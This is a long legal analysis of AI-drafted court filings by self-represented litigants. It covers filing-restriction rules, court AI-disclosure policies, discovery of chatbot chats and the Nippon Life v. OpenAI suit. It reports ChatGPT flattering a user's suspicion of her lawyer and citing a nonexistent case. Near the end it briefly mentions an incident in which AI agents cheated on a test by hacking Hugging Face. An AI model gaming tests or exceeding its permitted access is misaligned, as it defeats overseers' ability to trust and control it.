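Length limits apply to everyone, including first-time filers. The standard federal limit for a main appeal brief is 30 pages or 13,000 words, though individual appeals courts can change it. The plaintiff whom a California judge ordered to pay Arnold & Porter more than $66,000 filed a 456-page appeal brief, most of it motions he had already filed in the lower court. Length limits can stop a brief that long, but they don't restrict how many short motions someone files.

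Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a complaint to contain "a short and plain statement of the claim." In *Driver v. Super Steel LLC* (2026), a federal court told a plaintiff that his amended complaints were too long and contained too many claims to meet that rule. It also ordered him to file a statement about his use of AI so that it could decide how to screen the complaints. A judge could go further and forbid a particular litigant to use AI, but published examples are hard to find. A ban would also be hard to enforce because AI detectors are too unreliable to prove a violation.

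Judges can also respond by spending less time on each argument. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal decided *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, in which a man without a lawyer told her that he had prepared his submissions with AI. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who submit irrelevant AI-generated arguments, and that they will not always have time to explain at length why such an argument is baseless. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Griffin had noticed a growing number of long, aggressive and incomprehensible submissions and suspected that AI had generated at least some of them.

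Her ruling was a warning and did not restrict anyone's filings. Unlike a filing restriction, brief treatment of weak arguments can start with a person's first case. A judge who reads quickly may miss a good argument among the bad ones, and a litigant who gets no explanation may make the same argument again. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges still have to receive long submissions and consider what to do with them.

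### Forty motions in a first lawsuit

Suppose the warehouse worker who is suing her employer has never been to court. In four months she files forty motions drafted by a chatbot. Some ask for documents, others ask the judge to remove the employer's lawyers, and many ask him to reconsider earlier rulings. If each motion produces four docket entries, the forty motions add 160. The average self-represented case now has about 23 docket entries in its first 180 days. The judge finds thirty of her motions frivolous.

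| Rule | Would it reach her? |
|---|---|
| California's threshold of five cases | No, because she has no earlier cases |
| California's rule on repeated baseless motions | Yes, in state court, and the employer could ask for security |
| Federal filing restriction order | Probably not on the strength of one case |
| Federal judge's control over a pending case | Yes, by requiring permission for further motions |
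| Rule 11 | Yes, for the frivolous motions |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Yes in the Ninth Circuit, no in the Second |
| English limited civil restraint order | Yes, after two applications totally without merit |

California's prefiling order would give the employer only limited help. Outside family and probate cases, it covers only new lawsuits, so the plaintiff could keep filing motions in her current one. Requiring her to post security would have more effect, because her case would end if she could not pay.

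Section 1927 fits her conduct most closely. It makes a person who "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously" pay the extra costs. But the statute refers to lawyers and others "admitted to conduct cases." Appeals courts disagree about whether that includes people representing themselves, and Jacob notes that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Even where the statute applies, a court can only use it to make her pay money, which she may not have.

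The English order comes closest to solving the problem. It is based on hopeless applications within one case, takes effect early and leaves the litigant free to bring a different claim. An American judge can do something similar by barring the litigant from filing more motions in the case without permission, but that is up to the judge.

But if all forty motions were reasonable, none of the penalties in the table would apply. A judge could still set a schedule or limit the length of her papers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that advises businesses on AI-generated claims, says that vexatious-litigant remedies require a documented pattern of abuse, not just a large number of claims. Better chatbots could therefore create more work for courts through filings that judges have no grounds to restrict.

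Real cases already resemble the frivolous version. Futurism describes a couple who sued their homeowners' association over a minor dispute and used AI to produce hundreds of pages of court papers. Within weeks they accused the association and its lawyers of a racketeering conspiracy.

Restricting repeat filers can do little about the overall rise in lawsuits. Lewis's 71 cases, an extreme number for one person, equal less than 0.2% of the 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal year 2025. Most AI-flagged complaints come from people who seem to be suing for the first time. Orders that limit motions within a case might save more work if a few litigants produce most of the extra docket entries. Shah and Levy's averages do not show whether this is true, but researchers could check by counting how many entries in the same records come from the busiest 5% of cases.

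### Would wider restrictions shut out valid claims?

The main objection to wider restrictions is that a person with many bad filings can still have a good claim. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Polo (2026) asks the US Supreme Court whether the Constitution allows a state court to restrict the filings of a poor litigant who has no lawyer. A petition is only one side's argument, but courts also treat access to the courts as a constitutional right, which is why the federal test has so many steps.

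Rules that count lost cases are especially risky for people without lawyers, because they lose so often. In Mitchell Levy's federal data, self-represented plaintiffs won 4% of final judgments. If each of five cases had that chance of success, a plaintiff would lose all five

$$0.96^5 \approx 82\%$$

of the time. At the 51% rate for plaintiffs in cases with lawyers on both sides, the figure would be about 3%. Weak claims explain part of this difference, and California judges do not have to declare everyone who meets the threshold vexatious. Even so, five losses say much less about abuse than five findings that a case was frivolous, which is what New Hampshire and England look for.

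One reply is that most restrictions only add a check. Gleason wrote that hers "will not block Plaintiff's access to the judicial system," since a judge would let through any nonfrivolous paper filed in good faith. People with fee waivers already go through a similar screening when they file a complaint. This is a good defense of orders that require a judge's permission, but a weak one of Florida's, which require a lawyer's signature. Florida's orders completely shut out someone who cannot afford a lawyer, or who asks 80 of them and finds none willing to take the case, as Nan Zhong did.

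Courts also justify these orders as protecting other people who are waiting for a decision. When the Florida Supreme Court told its clerk to reject unsigned filings from Armando Arce, it relied on the right of others to have their legitimate papers reviewed on time. Repeat filings can harm opponents more directly. Jacob describes a Connecticut woman whose abusive former partner filed more than 56 motions against her in family court, along with nine applications for restraining orders. She put the cost at more than $515,000. A judge eventually stopped him from filing new restraining-order applications, but only in that court.

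The best response to the objection is to require the person to get permission before filing, but only in one case or one dispute. This protects the opponent, and a judge still reads whatever the person files next. Courts should require a lawyer's signature only as a last resort, when someone has abused the permission process itself.

### Proposals to change the rules

Jacob wants every state and the federal government to adopt the same definition of a vexatious litigant, based on Texas's, and to keep public lists. A shared definition would make it harder to escape an order by suing elsewhere, and clearer rules might protect people whom judges now label vexatious too easily. But six states have several grounds for applying the label, and Texas is the only one of them that doesn't include frivolous tactics in a single suit. Its definition would not cover the worker with forty motions, so California's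 would be a better model for that problem.

Jacob also proposes limiting fee waivers. Prisoners generally must pay the filing fee up front once courts have dismissed three of their cases or appeals as frivolous, malicious or legally inadequate. Extending this rule to everyone would have made Lewis pay $405 for each case she filed after her third such dismissal. But it would also stop a poor person with three dismissals from bringing a valid case, unless it included a safeguard like the exception for prisoners in imminent danger of serious injury.

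*UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a proposal that British judges more often order losing parties to pay costs. Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, argues that AI has changed the "economics of litigation." Costs orders can apply even to a first-time litigant. However, they have little effect on someone with no money, and the fear of a large bill may keep a cautious person with a good claim out of court.

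Raising the fee for a lawsuit also does not limit the number of papers filed in it. Federal trial courts charge a fee to open a case but generally none to file a motion, so once the worker has paid that fee, she can file forty motions without paying the court more.

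## Court rules on the use of AI by litigants

Court rules on AI apply to everyone who files a paper, unlike filing restriction orders, which apply to one person who has already abused the courts. American courts disagree about whether litigants must disclose their use of AI, but most of the rules make litigants responsible for checking what the AI wrote. No published study has measured whether any of these rules reduces false citations.

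### How many rules there are

In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal court in Dallas, issued the first American standing order on AI, which applied to every case before him. Each lawyer had to sign the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, promising either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check its text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. Above the Law (2023) reports that Starr would strike any filing from a lawyer who had not submitted the certificate. The certificate covered only lawyers, but many newer rules also cover self-represented litigants.

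The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, shows that bans on AI are rare. Around December 2025, it had 190 entries tagged as requiring disclosure or verification, 479 as suggesting caution and 5 as prohibiting AI. These figures count entries rather than courts. One entry can carry several tags, a single judge's order counts as much as a statewide rule, and the entries include court decisions and policies for judges. The figures also predate several statewide rules from 2026.

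The number of states with AI policies for litigation depends on whose policies are counted. Stateline's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* found court systems with AI policies in at least 11 states as of January 2026. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, counts 38 states, but it includes guidance from bar associations.

### Disclosure

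The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas replaced differing individual orders with one rule for briefs, in force since September 3, 2024. Under *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), a brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page" under a set heading. The judge can also order the party to identify which parts AI helped prepare. The rule covers any party who files a brief, with or without a lawyer, and specifies no penalty.

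Judges have enforced the rule anyway. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade found that a lawyer had broken it by not disclosing AI use in a summary judgment response. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reports that the sanction was not for fake citations.

The Texas AI disclosure rule covers only briefs, although the R Street Institute describes it as covering any AI-assisted filing. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports on a man who sued a credit union without a lawyer. The judge held that the man could not have broken the rule even if he had used AI to write his amended complaint, and let his contract claim go forward.

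Under the rule, anyone who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared" with generative AI. A self-represented litigant who does not know about the rule and uses ChatGPT to prepare a brief therefore makes a false certification by omitting the disclosure.

The New York State Unified Court System took the opposite approach. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in effect since June 1, states that courts should neither prohibit litigants from using AI nor require them to disclose it. Judges may still write their own rules, but the order encourages them to adopt a model rule. Under that rule, anyone who signs a paper prepared with AI certifies that they have reviewed it and found no "fabricated or fictitious content." The rule applies to both lawyers and parties, and breaching it can lead to sanctions.

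The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) gives the drafting committee's reasons for the policy. Litigants already had a duty not to submit false material, so the committee saw no benefit in the court knowing that AI helped write a paper they had properly reviewed. It also worried that vague and inconsistent orders from individual judges would discourage the use of helpful AI tools. The policy applies only at filing, so a judge can still ask about AI later if a citation looks invented.

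New York has the better argument. Disclosure might help a judge decide which papers to check, but Stanford researchers found signs of AI in 72% of self-represented people's complaints in Santa Clara County in 2026. If briefs are similar and everyone who used AI disclosed it, a judge who checked only the papers with a disclosure would skip only 28 in every 100. If some litigants hid their use of AI, the judge would miss any invented cases in their papers. Honest litigants would face extra suspicion, and detectors are too unreliable to catch those who didn't disclose.

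Broad definitions of AI make this worse. A standing order quoted below requires disclosure of AI used "in any capacity," which could include a grammar checker or the summary at the top of web search results. New York defines AI just as broadly, but its model rule only requires people to check their papers, so applying it to too many papers does little harm.

### Certification

Several states have adopted or are considering rules that require litigants to vouch for their citations. In June 2026, the Florida Supreme Court adopted rules under which lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that their citations exist and are accurate, or face sanctions, according to LaGrone's *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (2026). Connecticut's judges issued a similar requirement that month, covering evidence as well as legal authorities. Law360's *Connecticut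 Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that a breach can end the case. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's highest court was considering a verification rule in November, according to Couloumbis's *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (2026). Texas has proposed that people who sign filings also vouch for their quotations and descriptions of holdings, Demir notes.

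The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) imposes one of the strictest certification requirements. "All counsel and pro se parties" who used AI must name the tool and certify "under penalty of perjury" that they reviewed the document for accuracy and for "use of good and applicable law."

These rules differ in how much legal skill they require. A litigant can usually meet New York's standard, that a filing contain nothing invented, by looking up each case in a free database and reading the quoted passages. Florida's standard of accuracy is harder to meet, because the litigant must also understand what the court decided in each case. Northern Georgia's is the hardest of the three, because checking that a decision remains good law generally requires a paid citator. Few judges would pursue perjury charges over an honest mistake about a precedent,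 but the threat may frighten careful litigants more than careless ones.

Macintosh Zheng's objection, that people who trust a chatbot will sign any certificate in good faith, applies to all of these rules. The New York committee answers that its model rule also educates litigants by warning them that AI tools can produce fictitious citations. The warning only works if litigants read it before they file. A one-line warning above the signature on court forms, with a link to a free citation lookup page, would reach more of them than a rule on a judge's website.

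### Prohibition

O'Neal's *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support* reports that one federal judge in northern Ohio forbids any use of AI in his cases. A ban is the simplest rule to state, and it would prevent invented citations if everyone obeyed it. But the New York committee concluded that people would struggle to comply, because software companies are building AI into ordinary programs, where people can use it without knowing. A ban mostly slows lawyers down, but it may take away the only help available to a person who cannot afford one. It also puts litigants who obey it at a disadvantage against those who do not.

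Some rules make an exception for legal research services. Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker*, kept by a Harvard law student, points out that treating Lexis and Westlaw differently from other AI may disadvantage people who cannot afford these services. The Denton County District Courts in Texas avoid this problem in their *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists the AI products of Lexis and Westlaw alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

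### Reminders of existing duties

The Illinois Supreme Court (2024) decided that it needed no new rule. Its policy authorizes litigants to use AI and holds both lawyers and self-represented people "accountable for their final work product." They must review AI-generated text thoroughly before submitting it. The policy took effect on January 1, 2025, and courts should not require disclosure of AI use in a pleading, according to 2Civility's *Illinois Supreme Court Releases Policy on AI in State Courts*. The announcement includes no separate penalty for using AI badly, and the penalties in the state's existing rules apply.

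Some federal courts address people without lawyers more directly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas cautions them in its local rules that AI tools may produce factual and legal errors. O'Neal reports that the federal court for central Georgia warns self-represented litigants that it can sanction them for inaccurate filings or for papers meant to harass or delay.

The R Street Institute considers rules that require review of AI-assisted papers redundant because lawyers must already verify their citations. That is mostly true for lawyers, but self-represented litigants do not study professional conduct rules or attend training courses, and many have never heard of Rule 11. Reminding them of the existing duty gives them new information without adding a requirement they could break by accident.

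### Rules in Canada, England and Australia

Other countries have tried similar approaches. Canada's Federal Court, in a notice updated in May 2024, requires parties to declare at the start of a document if it contains AI-generated content. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, is less strict. It notes that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get, and suggests that judges ask them what they did to check its answers.

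Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has banned the use of generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements. It allows generative AI for legal arguments if the author verifies the citations. This partial ban is easier to justify than a complete one, because a witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own recollection.

### Do the rules work?

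Evidence so far consists of scattered incidents. A few months after the Illinois policy took effect, Judge Jeffrey Goffinet, who had co-chaired the task force behind it, received a brief that cited a nonexistent case. He told Stateline that he searched two research systems for the case and then looked for the printed volume in the courthouse library. One brief does not show that the policy failed, since there might have been more such briefs without it. Goffinet never expected a rule to stop people from using AI, and said courts cannot be "a dam across a river that's already flowing at flood capacity."

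A new rule may lead judges to look harder for false citations and write about them more often, so counts of reported fabrications cannot show whether the rule reduces them. A better test would compare random samples of briefs from northern Texas before and after September 2024, and do the same in eastern Texas, where the court only cautions litigants. If 2% of briefs contained an invented case and the rule halved that share, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 2,300 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Every citation would need checking, but automated checkers could do much of this work, with people reviewing what they flag.

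Compliance with disclosure rules is even harder to measure, since researchers would need to know which briefs AI had helped write.

### Whether the other side can read the conversations

A litigant who works on her case with a chatbot creates a record of her doubts, weak points and abandoned arguments, which her opponent would want to see. Attorney-client privilege probably does not cover this record, because a chatbot is not a lawyer. The work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, offers better protection. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative," so its text does not require that a lawyer prepare them.

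Trial courts decided several such disputes in 2026. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* and the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* describe the first two in the table, and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) covers *Tate Group*.

| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | What the other side could get |
|---|---|---|
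| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Nothing |
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court in New York, February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | The conversations |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | The name of the AI tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | Head of a company with lawyers | Case documents given to ChatGPT |
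| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | Defendant without a lawyer | Nothing |

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a man suing his former employer for discrimination refused to say which AI tool he was using. The judge, Maritza Braswell, who has said that AI improves the pleadings she sees, first held that work-product protection extends to people without lawyers. A 1970 amendment had widened the rule to cover material that parties prepare themselves, and a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate.

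She then considered whether he had lost the protection by sharing his thoughts with an AI company. A litigant normally loses the protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent much more likely to get it. Typing into a chatbot does neither, even if the company stores the text. Braswell compared using a chatbot to sending email, which also passes through other companies' systems without ending all expectation of privacy.

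In *Heppner*, by contrast, the court held that what a defendant had produced with Claude, without direction from his lawyers, was not work product. Braswell distinguished the case because it was criminal and because a person without a lawyer cannot act apart from one. But some criminal defendants also represent themselves, and these rulings do not decide whether their conversations with AI would be protected.

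In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), heard in the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for everything John Recchio had typed into ChatGPT about the case and the answers he received. The judge adopted Braswell's reasoning and quashed the subpoena. She also denied the plaintiffs' request to restrict Recchio's filings, but she wrote that his AI use "frustrates the litigation" and warned him that he could be sanctioned for breaking New York's new AI rule.

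By July, other courts had reached the same result for self-represented litigants, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). These are all trial-court rulings, and Lewis Brisbois (*Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*, 2026) expects appeals courts to take up the question.

Even when the protection applies, an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing that they have a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the information. The protection also covers only what someone prepared for litigation. If the warehouse worker complained to a chatbot about her supervisor months before she thought of suing, her employer could argue that those messages are ordinary evidence, like a text to a friend.

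### Confidential documents

During discovery, each side may mark documents it hands over as confidential, and a protective order limits what the other side can do with them. Braswell added a clause on AI to the order in *Morgan*. It bars anyone from uploading confidential information to an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibits training on the information, prohibits sharing it except as needed to deliver the service, and lets the user delete it. The litigant must keep written proof of these terms.

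Braswell acknowledged that the clause rules out most free and cheap chatbots and "disadvantages pro se litigants." Vendors often sell accounts with the necessary terms only to organizations, or at prices an individual is unlikely to pay. Morgan also had ten days to name any tool he had already put confidential material into, so that the company could find out where its information had gone.

The restriction would affect the warehouse worker where she most needs help. The personnel files of comparable colleagues could prove her claim, but employers tend to mark such documents confidential. Her opponent's lawyers could use a suitable AI system to summarize hundreds of pages, while she would have to read them herself. She could still ask a chatbot what to look for, since the order restricts only uses that involve confidential information. Braswell also cautioned both sides against marking too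 much as confidential. A court could go further and require the employer to justify each marking when the other side has no lawyer.

Another court has barred litigants from uploading even material that nobody had marked confidential, according to EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026). The ban is hard to justify for ordinary documents, which a litigant could usually show to a friend or a consultant. Uploading also carries a practical risk after the *Tate Group* ruling, which required the company to disclose which case documents it had shared with ChatGPT, although its conversations stayed private.

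### Guidance and tools from the courts

Courts can also help people use AI well. Braswell's order opens with a short summary, addressed to Morgan, of what he must disclose and which chatbots he may not use for confidential material. Writing such a summary takes a judge a few minutes, and it reaches the litigant when the rule matters to him.

New York's committee is exploring AI guidance for everyone. It suggests adding advice on AI to the written information that self-represented litigants receive at the start of a case, and posting videos on the courts' self-help website. The committee notes that lawyers can learn about AI in training courses, while self-represented litigants have few such chances and may be especially tempted by a tool that produces a polished brief in seconds.

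Some courts offer their own chatbots. The Alaska Virtual Assistant searches the court system's official self-help guides to answer questions and links to the passages it uses. SANDI, developed in Florida, explains court procedures in several languages. New York is planning a pilot in Nassau County's family court, where AI would help people complete their intake forms, which often cause delays.

A tool that draws only on court guides has much less opportunity to invent a case than a general chatbot. But like the courts' handbooks, it cannot tell a litigant whether her claim is strong or which facts to put first. The New York committee is considering tools that would help draft pleadings and motions, but it has not decided whether courts or legal aid groups should run them, or when such help would become the unauthorized practice of law. It also wants to test the tools before endorsing them.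 Many litigants will probably keep asking ChatGPT until courts offer something closer to advice.

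## Whether AI companies are responsible for what users file

Courts can penalize the person who signs a court paper, but an AI company doesn't sign the papers its chatbot writes. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life asked a federal court in Chicago to make OpenAI pay, in one of the first cases of its kind. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on October 9, with no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

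### A settled claim and about ninety filings

This account comes from the complaint by Nippon Life (2026) and gives only its side. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. In 2019 Nippon approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, but it stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She hired lawyers and sued. In January 2024 she settled, giving up every claim connected with the policy in exchange for a payment, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice," meaning she could not bring it again.

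A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied on January 7, 2025, that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that he was, and she fired her lawyers. She then told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to get out of it.

About two weeks later she filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. It relied on Rule 60(b), which lets a federal judge set aside a final judgment for a few specific reasons, including misconduct by an opposing party. She complained instead about her own lawyer, who she said had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion on February 13, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." The docket grew by 57 entries in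 the roughly three weeks between the motion and that ruling.

The day before the ruling, Dela Torre had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case. Nippon counts 30 papers in the first case after the motion to reopen. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One docket entry is on both of those lists, so the two cases total about 90 papers, including the motion to reopen and the complaints.

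Some of these papers would have been hard to justify no matter who wrote them. A subpoena in the closed case demanded Nippon's surveillance records within five days. After a judge gave Nippon's in-house lawyer more time because he had been in an accident, Dela Torre asked for proof of his injuries. She also cited *Carr v. Gateway* with a reference that matches no decision of that name. ChatGPT produced the same reference when Nippon asked it about the case, which is good evidence that hers came from ChatGPT.

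Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,300 per filing. It wants that money back, plus $10 million in punitive damages, about 33 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple are constitutional. Nippon also wants the court to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practicing law anywhere in Illinois. The second order could cut off ChatGPT's legal help for every user in the state.

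### Nippon's three claims

| Claim | What Nippon must prove | How Nippon connects it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | A valid contract that OpenAI knew about, a breach that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced, and damages | Dela Torre described the settlement to ChatGPT, which then drafted the papers that broke it |
| Abuse of process | An ulterior motive, and a use of legal process that is improper in ordinary litigation | Dela Torre filed papers to harass Nippon, and OpenAI aided her |
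| Unlicensed practice of law | Legal services in Illinois without a license | ChatGPT advised an Illinois resident and drafted her papers |

The interference claim depends on what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon relies on *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, in breach of the players' agreement with its publisher. That precedent is weaker than Nippon suggests, because the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial rather than holding the programmer liable, and because the program had little use except to break the agreement. It is also debatable whether Dela Torre broke the settlement by filing the first motion, since Rule 60(b) allows people to ask for relief from a final judgment.

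Abuse of process fits some of her filings better than others. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of American law that Nippon quotes, limits the claim to misuse of process, so wrongfully starting a case is not enough. The subpoena in a closed case is therefore Nippon's best example, but most of the 90 papers were motions and requests. Nippon must also show that someone who only helped can be liable. The four decisions it cites all come from outside Illinois, and Nippon itself says the helper must have taken part knowingly.

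### OpenAI's answer

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is software, not a person, and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT to represent herself, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require.

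Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because its motion says ChatGPT uses no legal skill but also calls it a helpful tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are compatible, since a law textbook is helpful without having any legal skill. But it is hard to believe that ChatGPT uses no legal skill when, as Nippon points out, it has passed the bar exam.

Nippon answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. To show that AI can act with something like intent, Nippon cited legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize without human correction. It later added OpenAI's own report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which the company described as "hyperfocused" on their goal, hacked the company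 Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face report undercuts the idea that these systems merely predict words, but it has little bearing on this case. Those agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to break a settlement. The complaint describes automated monitoring and human reviewers in general but identifies no employee who read Dela Torre's chats. Nippon may struggle to prove knowledge unless the court treats whatever a user types as something the company knows.

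### Is a chatbot practicing law?

The Illinois Supreme Court has defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers and giving clients legal advice. ChatGPT does both, and Escher and colleagues found that most chatbot responses in their audit gave advice that courts had reserved for lawyers. Kalish argues that if a friend without a law license had done the same for Dela Torre, the case would be easy to decide.

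Courts have applied these laws to software before. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practiced law without a license, partly because the software chose which property its users could protect from creditors. A federal judge in Texas ruled similarly in 1999 on Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms. The Texas legislature changed the law within months to allow such software if it clearly states that it does not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. Neither case involved a general-purpose chatbot.

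In response to Nippon's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person. That argument is weak, because OpenAI is a company and Illinois has prohibited corporations from practicing law since 1917. Kalish calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals.

A stronger objection is that these laws mainly protect clients. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said that the licensing requirement guarded a litigant "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." Nippon was the opponent and never relied on ChatGPT's advice, so Dela Torre would be a more natural plaintiff. The part of the statute that Nippon quotes makes a violator guilty of contempt of court and does not mention compensation for the other side.

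### Is the output a defective product?

*Designed to Cross*, published by Stanford Law School, argues that Nippon's case is really about product liability. It treats the design of the system as the problem, so a court would ask whether a safer design was available and would not need to decide whether software can practice law. Nippon's complaint makes no separate product liability claim, although its later brief relies on the doctrine.

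Product liability usually covers things rather than ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and the court held that the information in the book was not a product. Other courts have treated aviation charts as products because pilots use them like instruments. An AI-generated motion that a user can file unchanged is arguably closer to a chart than a book.

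In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed where they concerned the design of the app rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by a trial court, and other courts need not follow it.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, Illinois generally does not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon lost only money. The rule would also block claims by many litigants whose chatbots gave them bad legal advice. A person physically hurt by following a chatbot's medical advice is in a better position. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

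### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a false legal theory on Reddit, the law generally protects Reddit. An AI company could claim the same protection by arguing that its model only rearranges what the user typed and what other people wrote in its training data.

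That argument has a serious weakness because Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. In its own motion, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a system that "generates textual output." During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text could fall outside Section 230, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the law's scope.

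The First Amendment defense is more plausible. Legal advice is speech, and users have an interest in receiving it. *Upsolve v. James* (2025) concerned a nonprofit that wanted to train people without law licenses to advise on debt cases. The Second Circuit accepted that New York's licensing rules restrict speech, but held that they only had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet than strict scrutiny. The Florida judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. Neither defense appears in Kalish's or RTÉ's account of OpenAI's motion.

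### The user's own decision to file

OpenAI's most intuitive defense is that Dela Torre chose to file the papers. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's position as saying that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT. The timing helps OpenAI, because Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for legal help four days after she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case.

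However, her decision cannot be a complete defense to the interference claim. Only a party to a contract can break it, so inducing a breach always works through someone else's choice. Nippon must show that ChatGPT's influence made a difference, but it does not need to show that ChatGPT controlled her.

Nippon's best evidence concerns the number of filings. It argues that the litigant, who had no legal training and reported hand and elbow problems, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. That is plausible for the second and third dozen motions, but less so for the first dozen, which she might have written by hand. But the volume matters most to the abuse of process claim, for which Nippon must show that OpenAI knowingly helped.

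*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes it harder to hold OpenAI liable for what its users file. The Supreme Court ruled that letting a terrorist group use services open to everyone did not make social media companies liable for aiding the group's attack. The case involved a federal statute, so it does not control an Illinois claim, but OpenAI can use the same reasoning. Nippon can reply that Twitter did not write the terrorists' messages, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote the motions.

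Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about knowledge in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the shooter planned. But in Nippon's case, Dela Torre had described the important fact, the settlement, in the chat.

Since January 2026, a company in California cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The company can still argue that the user caused the harm.

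### Harm to users, opponents and courts

Bad legal advice from a chatbot can hurt three groups, and the law treats them differently. Users may lose a good claim, pay a sanction or, like Dela Torre, dismiss a lawyer who was right. They have the closest relationship with the AI company, but they also accepted its terms. RTÉ reports that OpenAI's users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. A user who sued would also have to prove that they would have won with better advice, which is difficult when so few self-represented plaintiffs win anyway.

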